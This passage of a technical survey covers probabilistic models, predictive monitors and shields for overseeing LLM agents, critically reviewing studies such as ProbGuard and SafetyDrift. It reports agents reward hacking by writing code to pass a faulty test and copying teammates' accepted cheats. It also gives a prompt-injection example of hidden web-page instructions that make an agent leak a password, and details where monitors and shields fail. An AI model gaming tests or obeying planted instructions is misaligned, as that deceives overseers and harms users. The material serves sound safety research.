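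A higher-order chain doesn't require the analyst to know which events matter. Model checkers can still solve it, because a chain that remembers n states is an ordinary chain whose states are sequences of length n. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with n. If tests and edits alternate, telling a fifth failure from a fourth requires remembering the last nine states, and with five working states there are almost two million sequences of that length. Most would never occur in the data, and many of the rest would occur only once or twice.

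Hidden-state models are more compact. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies one to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 answering benchmark questions in long conversations. This hidden-state model assumes that the conversation is in one of K hidden states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them like a Markov chain. For Claude on reasoning questions, the researchers chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state persisted from one question to the next with a probability between 0.93 and 0.98. For Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on reasoning, a single state predicted best.

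Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence between answers may make estimates overconfident, because their three-state model gave a wider interval for Claude's reliability than a one-state model, which treats answers as independent. But the evidence from the real conversations is weak. On held-out questions, the three-state model assigned the observed outcomes only about 1.2 times the probability that the one-state model did. Shuffling the answers, which removes any effect of order, left the interval about as wide as before. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the additional states rather than from dependence.

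On synthetic data where the answers depended on a hidden state, the hidden-state model's error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0075 for the independent model. When the answers were independent, the hidden-state model was less accurate than the simpler independent model, and its interval was almost six times as wide.

The learned states also have no clear meaning, so a safety rule can't refer to them, and a monitor can only estimate how likely the agent is to be in each one at a given moment. Computing time grows with the square of the number of states.

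### Context that the traces never contained

None of these models can learn how an agent reacts to a kind of context that is absent from its traces. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much this can matter when agents work in teams. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

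Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A related experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
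| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

If 70 of an analyst's 1,000 solo traces contained cheating, the 95% confidence interval for the cheating rate would be about 5.5% to 8.8%. That interval would be correct only for solo work, and the analyst could not use it to predict how often the agent cheats in a team. The analyst could add a state for "an accepted cheat is in view", but no solo trace would visit it.

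A small change in the instructions also changed how agents behaved. Vaid traced much of the cheating in teams with an empty record to one sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

The effect could last beyond the first problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. Most of the carryover depended on the conversation, which a state such as "starting a new problem" would leave out. These agents used a reasoning model, so the resistance to past errors that Sinha and colleagues found doesn't extend to every kind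 of history.

Shared work also makes runs dependent on one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, so the probability of cheating wasn't constant over time. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so traces from either problem alone would have given a badly misleading estimate for the other.

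Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary deployments. The dependence on context is still clear, because the experiments changed the context and kept the model the same.

### Changes after the traces were recorded

Even a learned model that fits its traces well can become outdated when the agent's language model, prompt, tools or tasks change, or when a monitor's interruptions alter the agent's behavior.

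Retraining an agent can change its behavior in some situations far more than it changes the overall success rate. Wang, An and their colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to avoid failed actions. Its overall success rate in ALFWorld rose from 31.4% to 41.2%, but in runs with at least one failed action it rose from 8.2% to 52.4%. A developer who applied the old chain to the retrained agent would greatly underestimate its chance of success after a failed action.

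A different mix of tasks can have a similar effect even if the agent does not change. If harder tasks raised fifth failures from 10% to 30% of visits to "test failed", the average risk there would rise from 3.9% to 9.7%. The traces should therefore come from the tasks the agent will receive. ProbGuard samples inputs uniformly by default, but a user who knows the real distribution can use that instead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collected ProbGuard's traces before deployment and did not update them during monitoring, but they list online updates as future work.

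*Drift detection* compares recent behavior with the old model, and its main drawback is delay. Suppose an update raises the chance that a run does harm from 2% to 5%. Wald's sequential test, started at the moment of the update, needs about 160 runs on average to detect this, and about eight of those runs will do harm. Changes in common behavior can be detected much sooner. If the agent began to use the shell for half of its edits instead of one in nine, the same kind of test would need only about six edits. But such changes may be harmless, and an agent may become more dangerous without changing its common behavior.

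An unannounced change is harder to detect because the right time to start the test is unknown. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention *change-point models*, which divide a record into segments with constant behavior and abrupt shifts between them. These suit a switch to a new language model. Modeling gradual drift requires transition probabilities that vary over time, which means estimating many more quantities.

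After the agent changes, the developer has to relearn the model. Adding new traces to the old counts takes little effort, but the estimates are slow to reflect the change. If 1,000 old runs had a 2% risk and 100 new runs have a 10% risk, the pooled estimate is 2.7%. Using only the new runs gives 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. An agent that changes every week may never produce enough runs for a precise estimate of any one version's risk.

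### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A Markov chain weights each input by how often it appeared in the traces, which is wrong when someone chooses the input to cause harm. Suppose an agent reads 20 web pages per run, and one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions that make the agent leak a password half the time. The chain gives the risk of a leak as 20 · 0.0001 · 0.5, or about 0.1% per run. If an attacker can put those instructions on a page the agent is sure to read, the risk rises to 50%. Recording more ordinary runs would still give an estimate of about 0.1%.

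An analyst can fix this by treating the input as *nondeterministic*, meaning that the model allows several inputs without assigning them probabilities. The model becomes an MDP in which the environment picks the page and the agent responds probabilistically. The query Pmax=? [ F leak ] then returns the probability of a leak under the attacker's best strategy. The analyst could treat a teammate's accepted cheat the same way, as an input the environment may or may not supply.

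The result therefore depends heavily on what the attacker can do. If the attacker controls all 20 pages, the maximum risk is almost 100%. If the analyst assumes at most one malicious page per run and adds a flag to the state to enforce this, the maximum is 50%. The worst case may be so high for any useful agent that it doesn't help distinguish careful agents from reckless ones.

The analyst also needs to know how the agent responds to each kind of input, including attacks too rare to appear in ordinary logs. Developers can collect traces of these responses by attacking the agent themselves. The 50% figure then applies only to the attacks they tried, and a real attacker who finds more persuasive instructions can push the actual probability above the computed maximum.

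## Warning of a violation while the agent runs

A learned chain gives the risk of a violation from every state, so a program that follows an agent through its run can warn of a violation before it happens. An ordinary runtime monitor detects a violation only when it happens, which is too late to prevent a collision or a leaked password. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a *predictive monitor* as a program that takes the history of a run and computes the probability that a forbidden pattern appears in the current step or the next k steps.

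### From a state to an alarm

With a learned chain, the monitor maps the agent's current situation to a state and looks up the probability that a run from that state stays safe. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not switch on a microwave with a fork inside. In their learned chain, the probability that the robot ever does this is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. If the user tolerates a risk of at most 5% (θ = 0.95), the monitor does nothing at the start and intervenes as soon as the fork goes in. This is two steps before the violation, when the robot can still take the fork out.

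This works because the two states differ greatly in risk. In the coding agent's four-state chain, however, the probability of staying safe is 96.1% in Edit and 98.0% in Test. A monitor with θ = 0.97 would intervene at every edit, and one with θ = 0.95 would never intervene, so neither would separate careful runs from reckless ones.

Monitors of this kind are older than LLM agents, and many used hidden Markov models. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor that learned such a model and assumed that the system was in its most likely hidden state. A more precise monitor keeps a probability for every hidden state, updates these probabilities after each observation and uses them to average the states' risks. For the agent whose tests had failed either once or five times, the earlier monitor would assume the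 likelier case, a first failure, and report a risk of 1%, while the averaging monitor would report 3.9%.

### ProbGuard's monitor

ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues, first appeared in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, and the current version appeared at ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. It learns a Markov chain from traces recorded before deployment. For each state in the chain, PRISM then computes the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state, written P=? [ G !unsafe ].

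Running PRISM at every decision would take 430 milliseconds on average. ProbGuard computes PRISM's results in advance and stores them, which reduces the delay to 5 to 8 milliseconds for small models, 28 for a model with 16 states and less than 50 for one with 32. These delays are negligible compared with the time an LLM takes to choose an action. In the driving tests, monitoring took about 101 milliseconds, as long as one control cycle of the car, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking about once every ten cycles.

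ProbGuard has two main responses to a low probability of staying safe. In *stop* mode, it ends the run. In *reflect* mode, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning contains the rule at risk, the current state, and the transition that makes a violation likely, with its probability. For example, if an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the chain gives an 86% probability of staying safe, below θ = 0.9, the warning may prompt the agent to turn off the stove first. The agent can also ignore the warning.

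### Tests on household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned the chain for each task from 30 traces.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
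| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. The table also allows a rough estimate of how well the monitor chose which runs to stop. Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe runs and safely completed runs add up to 100%, so every run appears to have been one or the other. At θ = 0.9, the monitor removed 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the good ones. At θ = 0.5, it removed 47% of the unsafe runs and 31% of the good ones. Stopping runs at random would remove equal shares of both, so the monitor did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

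Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed runs than stopping at θ = 0.5. They prevented about two thirds of the violations and preserved 80% of the completions.

It is less clear that the learned probabilities caused the improvement. General reminders to be careful, given at random moments, might also have helped, and the table has no such comparison. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this question for monitors whose predictions come from language models instead of Markov chains. In one setup, a program rejected any action with a bad forecast, explained why, and asked the agent to revise it. On digital office tasks with the model Qwen3.5-27B, this raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points,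 but the task completion score fell by 10.5. The interruptions themselves therefore seem to account for much of the gain in safety.

In another of their setups, the agent could request a forecast and then ignore it, as a ProbGuard agent can ignore a warning. On the office tasks, four models changed their actions after 88% to 95% of forecasts, but the measured rate of safety improvement was never above 20%. The average safety score was between 3.4 points lower and 2.6 points higher than without forecasts. ProbGuard's warnings may work better because, unlike these forecasts, they arrive without a request and name a specific rule. A direct test would compare them with warnings that contain a false state or a random probability.

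### Tests on driving

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system whose controller combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no LLM. In seven simulated scenarios that end in a violation, they measured the warning time, which is the time between the first alarm and the violation. They compared the monitor with REDriver, an earlier one that measures how far signals such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. REDriver raises an alarm when this margin falls below a threshold σ, so a higher σ makes it stricter. The table gives the warning times in seconds.

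| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
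| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation at every threshold. On safe drives, it raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but it raised them on 75% of drives at θ = 0.5 and on every drive at θ = 0.7.

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a setting where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A program that sounded an alarm at the start of every drive would also detect every violation, with longer warning times. Only the results at θ = 0.3 clearly show useful prediction. At that setting, four of the seven warnings came between 6 and 16 seconds ahead. The other three came less than a second ahead, and a hundredth of a second is too short to help a driver or a braking system.

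The comparison with REDriver also depends on the setting. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than the least strict REDriver in six of the seven scenarios. Against the strictest REDriver, it warned earlier in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. Warning times alone favor whichever monitor raises alarms more readily, so a fair comparison would first set both to the same rate of false alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which presents a failure monitor for LLM agents, uses a stricter procedure. It fixes the threshold before the test, then reports the warning time, the share of failures detected and the false alarms at that threshold.

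However, ProbGuard's threshold is easier to choose than REDriver's threshold σ. REDriver's margin mixes quantities such as speeds and distances, so the same σ can be strict for one rule and lax for another. A probability has the same meaning for every rule if it is accurate.

### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A monitor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the agent stays safe. For example, the agent should stay safe in about 80% of the situations that the monitor rates as 80% safe. Without calibration, a user can't choose θ by deciding how much risk to accept and has to find a workable value by trial and error.

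Wang and colleagues call ProbGuard's driving estimates "well-calibrated", but they support this with an example instead of a test. In a left-turn scenario, the chain gives a slow car a collision risk of 47.15% when nobody with priority is ahead and 56.78% when a vehicle with priority is. It makes sense that the second risk is higher, but 30 traces are too few to establish a ten-point difference between two states. For a risk near 50%, they leave a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points by the usual normal approximation, even when the risk is estimated from the start of a run.

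Their other results give some reason to doubt the probabilities. In the household tests at θ = 0.3, the monitor stopped a run only when the predicted risk was above 70%. This reduced unsafe runs by 11.5 percentage points and completed runs by 10.4, so only about 52% of the stopped runs would have become unsafe. This evidence is weak because the figures with and without the monitor may come from separate runs that differ by chance.

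The driving tests suggest the same. An alarm at θ = 0.5 means the predicted risk is above 50%, so at least half of the alarms should come before a violation. Alarms occurred in all of the unsafe drives and 75% of the safe ones. For at least half of these alarms to be correct, at least 43% of drives would have to be unsafe. That may be true of scenarios designed to provoke violations, but on ordinary roads the same probabilities would be far too high.

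### How to test calibration

The simplest way to test the monitor is to record its forecasts on new runs without intervening. The tester groups forecasts of similar size and compares each group's average forecast with the share of cases in that group that ended in a violation. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

A monitor can pass this test and still be nearly useless. Consider again the state "test failed", where the risk is 1% after a first failure and 30% after a fifth. The learned chain forecasts 3.9% on every visit, and 3.9% of visits do lead to harm, so the calibration error is zero. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore recommend *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting the true probability. One of these is the *Brier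 score*, for which lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast risk in case i, yᵢ is 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of cases. The chain with one state for all failures has a Brier score of 0.0375. A chain that separates first and fifth failures would have a score of 0.0299, so the Brier score shows a difference that the calibration error does not.

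Measuring how well forecasts rank cases doesn't show whether their probabilities are accurate. Raghu and colleagues asked an agent on customer-service tasks how confident it was of success at each step, and nearly all its answers were 90%, 95% or 100%. They then rescaled these numbers to fit the observed success rate. A standard measure of ranking changed by only 0.01, because the order of the forecasts stayed almost the same. But under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the forecasts went from far worse than a constant forecast equal to the average success rate to slightly better than it. Cho and colleagues' result of 64% for ProbGuard measured ranking, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% risk.

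A more direct test is to restart the agent many times from the same point and compare the forecast with the share of continuations that end in a violation. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this for text generation, with an unrelated program also named ProbGuard. They sample 16 continuations of each unfinished answer, train their program to predict the unsafe share, and measure its accuracy with the Brier score and the calibration error. With an agent, the tester would need a simulator that can restore the entire situation, including files and conversation history. Sixteen continuations would also be too few to estimate small risks, because if the true risk is 4%, all 16 will be harmless about half the time.

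Another possibility is *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to attach error bounds to forecasts without assuming a particular model. Dantas and colleagues found that researchers had not yet used it to monitor the safety of agents.

### How an intervention changes the agent

ProbGuard learns its chain from traces of an agent running without a monitor. Once the monitor adds a warning to the prompt, the agent reads text that was in none of those traces, and the probabilities of its next steps may change. Suppose the agent has received a warning about the stove and is still in the same state. The chain gives the same 86% probability of staying safe whether the agent is about to turn off the stove or has disregarded the warning. The developer could add "has received a warning" to the state, but would then need new traces recorded with the monitor on.

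Relearning the chain from monitored runs can also disable a useful warning. Suppose 60% of runs from some state stay safe without a warning and 90% with one. With θ = 0.8, the monitor warns in this state because the chain's probability of staying safe is 60%. If the developer relearns the chain only from monitored runs, that probability rises to 90%, so the warnings stop and only 60% of runs stay safe again. The next update would bring the warnings back. To avoid this, the developer has to estimate the probability of staying safe separately with and without a warning.

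Stopping a run also prevents the developer from learning how it would have ended. Counting stopped runs as safe makes every alarm look false, and leaving them out makes the agent look safer than it is. Raghu and colleagues have a method for scoring forecasts on unfinished runs, but it assumes that the runs ended for a reason unrelated to their risk, such as a step limit. A monitor that stops runs because they look dangerous violates this assumption. In a simulator, the developer can let the agent continue after a random share of alarms and record what happens, but this is not an option where a violation would do real damage.

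### Monitors since ProbGuard

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use a similar method to predict when an office agent will leak data. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Rules assign each of the 60 combinations one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of the runs to learn a separate chain for each of four kinds of task. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

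The limit on steps is necessary because these chains have no state for finishing a task. "Violated" is the only absorbing state, so the computed probability of eventually reaching it is 100% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough, though they add that real agents finish and stop. The 100% follows from how they built the model. The coding agent's risk would also rise from 3.9% to 100% if its chain had no Done state and every test led back to Edit.

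On 72 test runs, their monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. However, the monitor knew which kind of task the agent was doing, and this information alone predicts the outcome almost perfectly:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
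|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A program that flagged every run in the first two rows, without observing the agent, would catch 97% of the violations and raise false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The results therefore don't show that following the agent's states helps. The count of 100 violations may also be too high, because the labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used. Sending an email after reading sensitive data can count as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first.

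When Dhodapkar and Pishori combined all four kinds of task in one chain, the "mild" level had a 46% risk of a violation within five steps and the "critical" level only 30%. Mild states occurred mostly in tasks that nearly always ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in every kind of task. A monitor that used the combined chain would have rated mild states as riskier than critical ones. Within each kind of task, the risks had the expected order.

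Other recent systems don't use a small set of states. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces hand-made states with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to. Such a model can use details that a handful of predicates leaves out, but long-range prediction remains difficult. Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models as predictors on recorded runs. Several detected far fewer risky steps when they had to predict beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy barely fell, because most steps are safe and missing the risky ones adds few errors.

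Skurka and colleagues try to make learned monitors overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. They learn a hidden Markov model with an interval for each transition probability, and their monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those intervals. In a simulation in which one robot tracks another, a monitor with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the test traces, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference matters most in rarely visited states. In a benchmark built to contain such states, the monitor with single estimates rated some high-risk situations as low-risk. The interval monitor gave higher risk estimates in these states because the lack of data made its intervals wide.

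The extra caution takes more computing time, about 20 milliseconds per estimate in one benchmark, compared with 1.8 without it. It also requires the learner to see the variables that define the true state. When the researchers hid some of these variables in a simulated board game, the interval monitor underestimated the risk on many traces.

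## Blocking risky actions with a shield

ProbGuard's monitor stops a run or adds a warning to the prompt based on the risk of the agent's current state. A *shield* removes risky actions before the agent can take them and leaves the other actions available. It needs a separate risk for each action, so its model has to be an MDP. For the coding agent with an edit tool and a riskier shell, a shield can block the shell and let the agent keep using the edit tool.

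### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed preventing this with a shield, which a program computes in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software for the first approach. It computes the risk of every action in every state and hides the unsafe actions from the agent.

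Under Alshiekh and colleagues' non-probabilistic shield, an action is safe if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the environment does. Checking this requires looking ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield is guaranteed to keep the agent out of forbidden states if the model includes everything the real environment could do.

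By this standard the coding agent has no safe way to edit, because both tools sometimes lead to Harm. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow some risk. For each action a, a model checker computes v(a), the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after choosing a. With the edit tool now and at every later edit, the risk is 2.0%. With the shell now and the edit tool afterwards, it is

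v(shell) = 0.10 + 0.90 · 0.0099 = 0.109

where 0.0099 is the risk from Test if the agent never uses the shell again.

An *absolute* shield blocks every action whose v(a) exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 5%, it blocks the shell. In some states every action may exceed the limit, and the agent then has nothing left to do. Jansen and colleagues avoid this with a *relative* shield, which allows an action if

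δ · v(a) ≤ v\*

where v\* is the lowest v(a) in that state and δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. The shell carries 5.5 times the lowest risk, so this shield blocks it too.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man. They learned the ghosts' behavior from observations and computed risks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in a learned model accumulate over longer periods. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the average score, but the agent still won no games because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded.

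### A shield that blocks the safer tool

Suppose an analyst's log contains 180 edits, 160 made with the edit tool and 20 with the shell. The shell does harm 10% of the time. If all 20 shell calls happen to be harmless, which has a 12% chance, a model learned by counting gives the shell zero risk. In that model, an agent that always uses the shell never does harm, so v(shell) and v\* are both zero. If the edit tool did harm at least once in its 160 calls, which has an 80% chance, the model gives it a risk above zero. The relative shield then blocks the edit tool for every δ above zero, since no positive number is less than or equal to zero.

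About one in ten logs would produce such a shield. The agent would then have to use the shell for every edit, and its risk per run would be 18.2%, compared with 3.9% without a shield.

Other rules are less fragile. One blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below λ times that of the safest action. The table shows what each rule does if the learned model has the correct 1% for the edit tool.

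| Rule | With the true probabilities | After 20 harmless shell calls |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, limit 5% | Blocks the shell | Blocks nothing |
| Relative risk, δ = 0.5 | Blocks the shell | Blocks the edit tool |
| Relative safety, λ = 0.95 | Blocks the shell | Blocks nothing |

The absolute rule and the relative safety rule also fail here, but they leave the agent no worse off than without a shield.

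A better remedy is to use the upper end of a confidence interval for each risk. After 20 harmless calls, the 95% upper bound on the shell's risk per call is 14%. If the edit tool did harm twice in 160 calls, its upper bound is 4%, and the relative shield correctly blocks the shell. But these cautious figures also give the edit tool a risk of 7.5% per run, so an absolute shield with a limit of 5% would reject both tools. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from interval MDPs. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the action that comes closest to it, along with any others within a small margin.

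### Risk over a whole run

Even with a perfect model, a shield that checks one action at a time may not keep the total risk below its limit. Suppose the limit is 15%, and using the shell once carries a risk of 10.9% if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. The shield allows it. At the next edit the calculation is the same, so the shield allows it again. An agent that uses the shell every time passes every check but has a risk of 18.2%, because the shield doesn't make it follow the safest choices that the 10.9% figure assumes.

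A designer could instead assume that the agent will make the riskiest later choices. The edit tool would then have a risk of 10%, because the agent might use the shell for all its later edits. Allowing only actions with a risk below the limit would then bound the total risk, but a 5% limit would block both tools.

Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that this conflict has no perfect solution. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a harmful one, and the probability of harm may be at most 50%. A policy that does harm in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield observes only which room the agent has entered. To avoid interfering with either policy, it must allow the harmful action in both rooms, but then it also allows a policy that always does harm.

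Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a safe shield that would become unsafe if it were any more permissive. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider recorded choices one at a time, adding each if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. This guarantee requires full knowledge of the MDP. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, an existing kind of relative shield blocked nothing and left the risk at 24%. The new shield kept it at 20% and allowed 66% of the agent's choices. In all their test problems, some policy had zero risk, so the relative shield of Jansen and colleagues allowed no risky choices, just as it blocks the edit tool in the example.

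How far ahead the shield looks also affects safety. In one test in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but is dangerous. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the trained agent ended up in an unsafe state in 40% of runs. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, this never happened. But looking further ahead can make an agent less useful. In a task where the agent earns rewards near a gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 6 cut unsafe runs from 47% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

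### Learning the model while the agent trains

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) builds shields without an initial model of the environment. The agent starts with a shield that allows everything. After every 1,000 training runs, the program applies IOALERGIA, the state-merging algorithm for MDPs, to all the traces so far and computes a new shield from the resulting model. It repeats this 30 times. An earlier method, in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), also infers its model during training, but Tappler and colleagues note that it assumes an environment without randomness.

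The researchers tested the method on 24 simulated grids with pits and slippery tiles, using three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit, and lost half a point for each step. The program that learned the MDP received only the type of terrain and which neighboring tiles were pits, not the agent's coordinates. The shield used the relative safety rule with λ = 0.95 and looked two steps ahead. They repeated each experiment 30 times, with and without a shield.

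| Layout | Three smallest grids | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag path between pits | Almost no difference | Shielded agents learned faster and fell into fewer pits |
| Slippery shortcuts | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| Walls and pits | Almost no difference | Shielded agents learned faster and fell into fewer pits |

In the fourth-smallest zigzag grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 runs, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the largest grid with walls, all shielded agents reached the goal reliably after about 18,000 runs, while unshielded agents still did not do so consistently after 30,000. In the slippery shortcuts grids, the agents found safe paths without a shield, perhaps because the best paths there were farther from the pits. In the grids with walls, the shield helped when the learned MDP had fewer states than the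 grid had tiles.

The shield did little at the start, and in the larger zigzag grids, agents with a shield still fell into pits in nearly every early run. The learned MDP can contain a pit only after an agent has fallen into one, so the method needs violations to learn from. In the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls also varied widely between repetitions until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned MDPs lacked information that mattered for safety.

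During training, the program treats actions that the agent has never tried in a given state as harmless, because otherwise the shield would prevent the agent from exploring. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend assuming that such actions will cause a violation.

The shield's guarantee holds for the learned MDP, but it holds in the real environment only if the learned states and probabilities are correct. IOALERGIA is guaranteed to learn these correctly only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the labels meet its determinism condition. The simplified labels in these grids did not meet this condition, which made some of the learned MDPs larger than the grids. Tappler and colleagues say that their method cannot enforce absolute safety.

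A shield also affects the data used to learn its next version. If it wrongly allows a dangerous action, the agent will take that action and the resulting harm will correct the estimate. For example, the coding agent whose shield blocks the edit tool would make ten more shell calls on average before the first harm. If the shield wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent produces no new traces of that action, so the error can last. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps when it explores. Even so, in a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, a cautious shield kept the agent on a familiar route although safer ones may have existed. Less familiar states had wider intervals, which made them look more dangerous.

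### Checking a policy without predicting the agent

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks risky tool calls without learning how the agent behaves. It intercepts each call and computes the probability that the call would break a security policy, given what the agent has done so far. The uncertainty comes from tools that make mistakes, such as detectors of personal data.

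Suppose an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and emails the merged file to an outside company. A detector gives a 90% probability that A is sensitive and a 20% probability that B is, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If all these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

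0.9 · 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 · 0.1) · 0.2 = 0.272

But the redaction tool might fail only on sensitive files, and only when B is harmless. The two ways to leak then have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 and never coincide, so the total is 0.3, the highest value that any pattern of correlations can produce. A monitor with a limit just below 0.3 would block the email if it used this worst-case probability, but allow it if it used the probability calculated under independence. The difference can be much larger. Under independence, running the redaction tool twice reduces its failure rate from 10% to 1%, but a tool that misses a name the first time may well miss it again.

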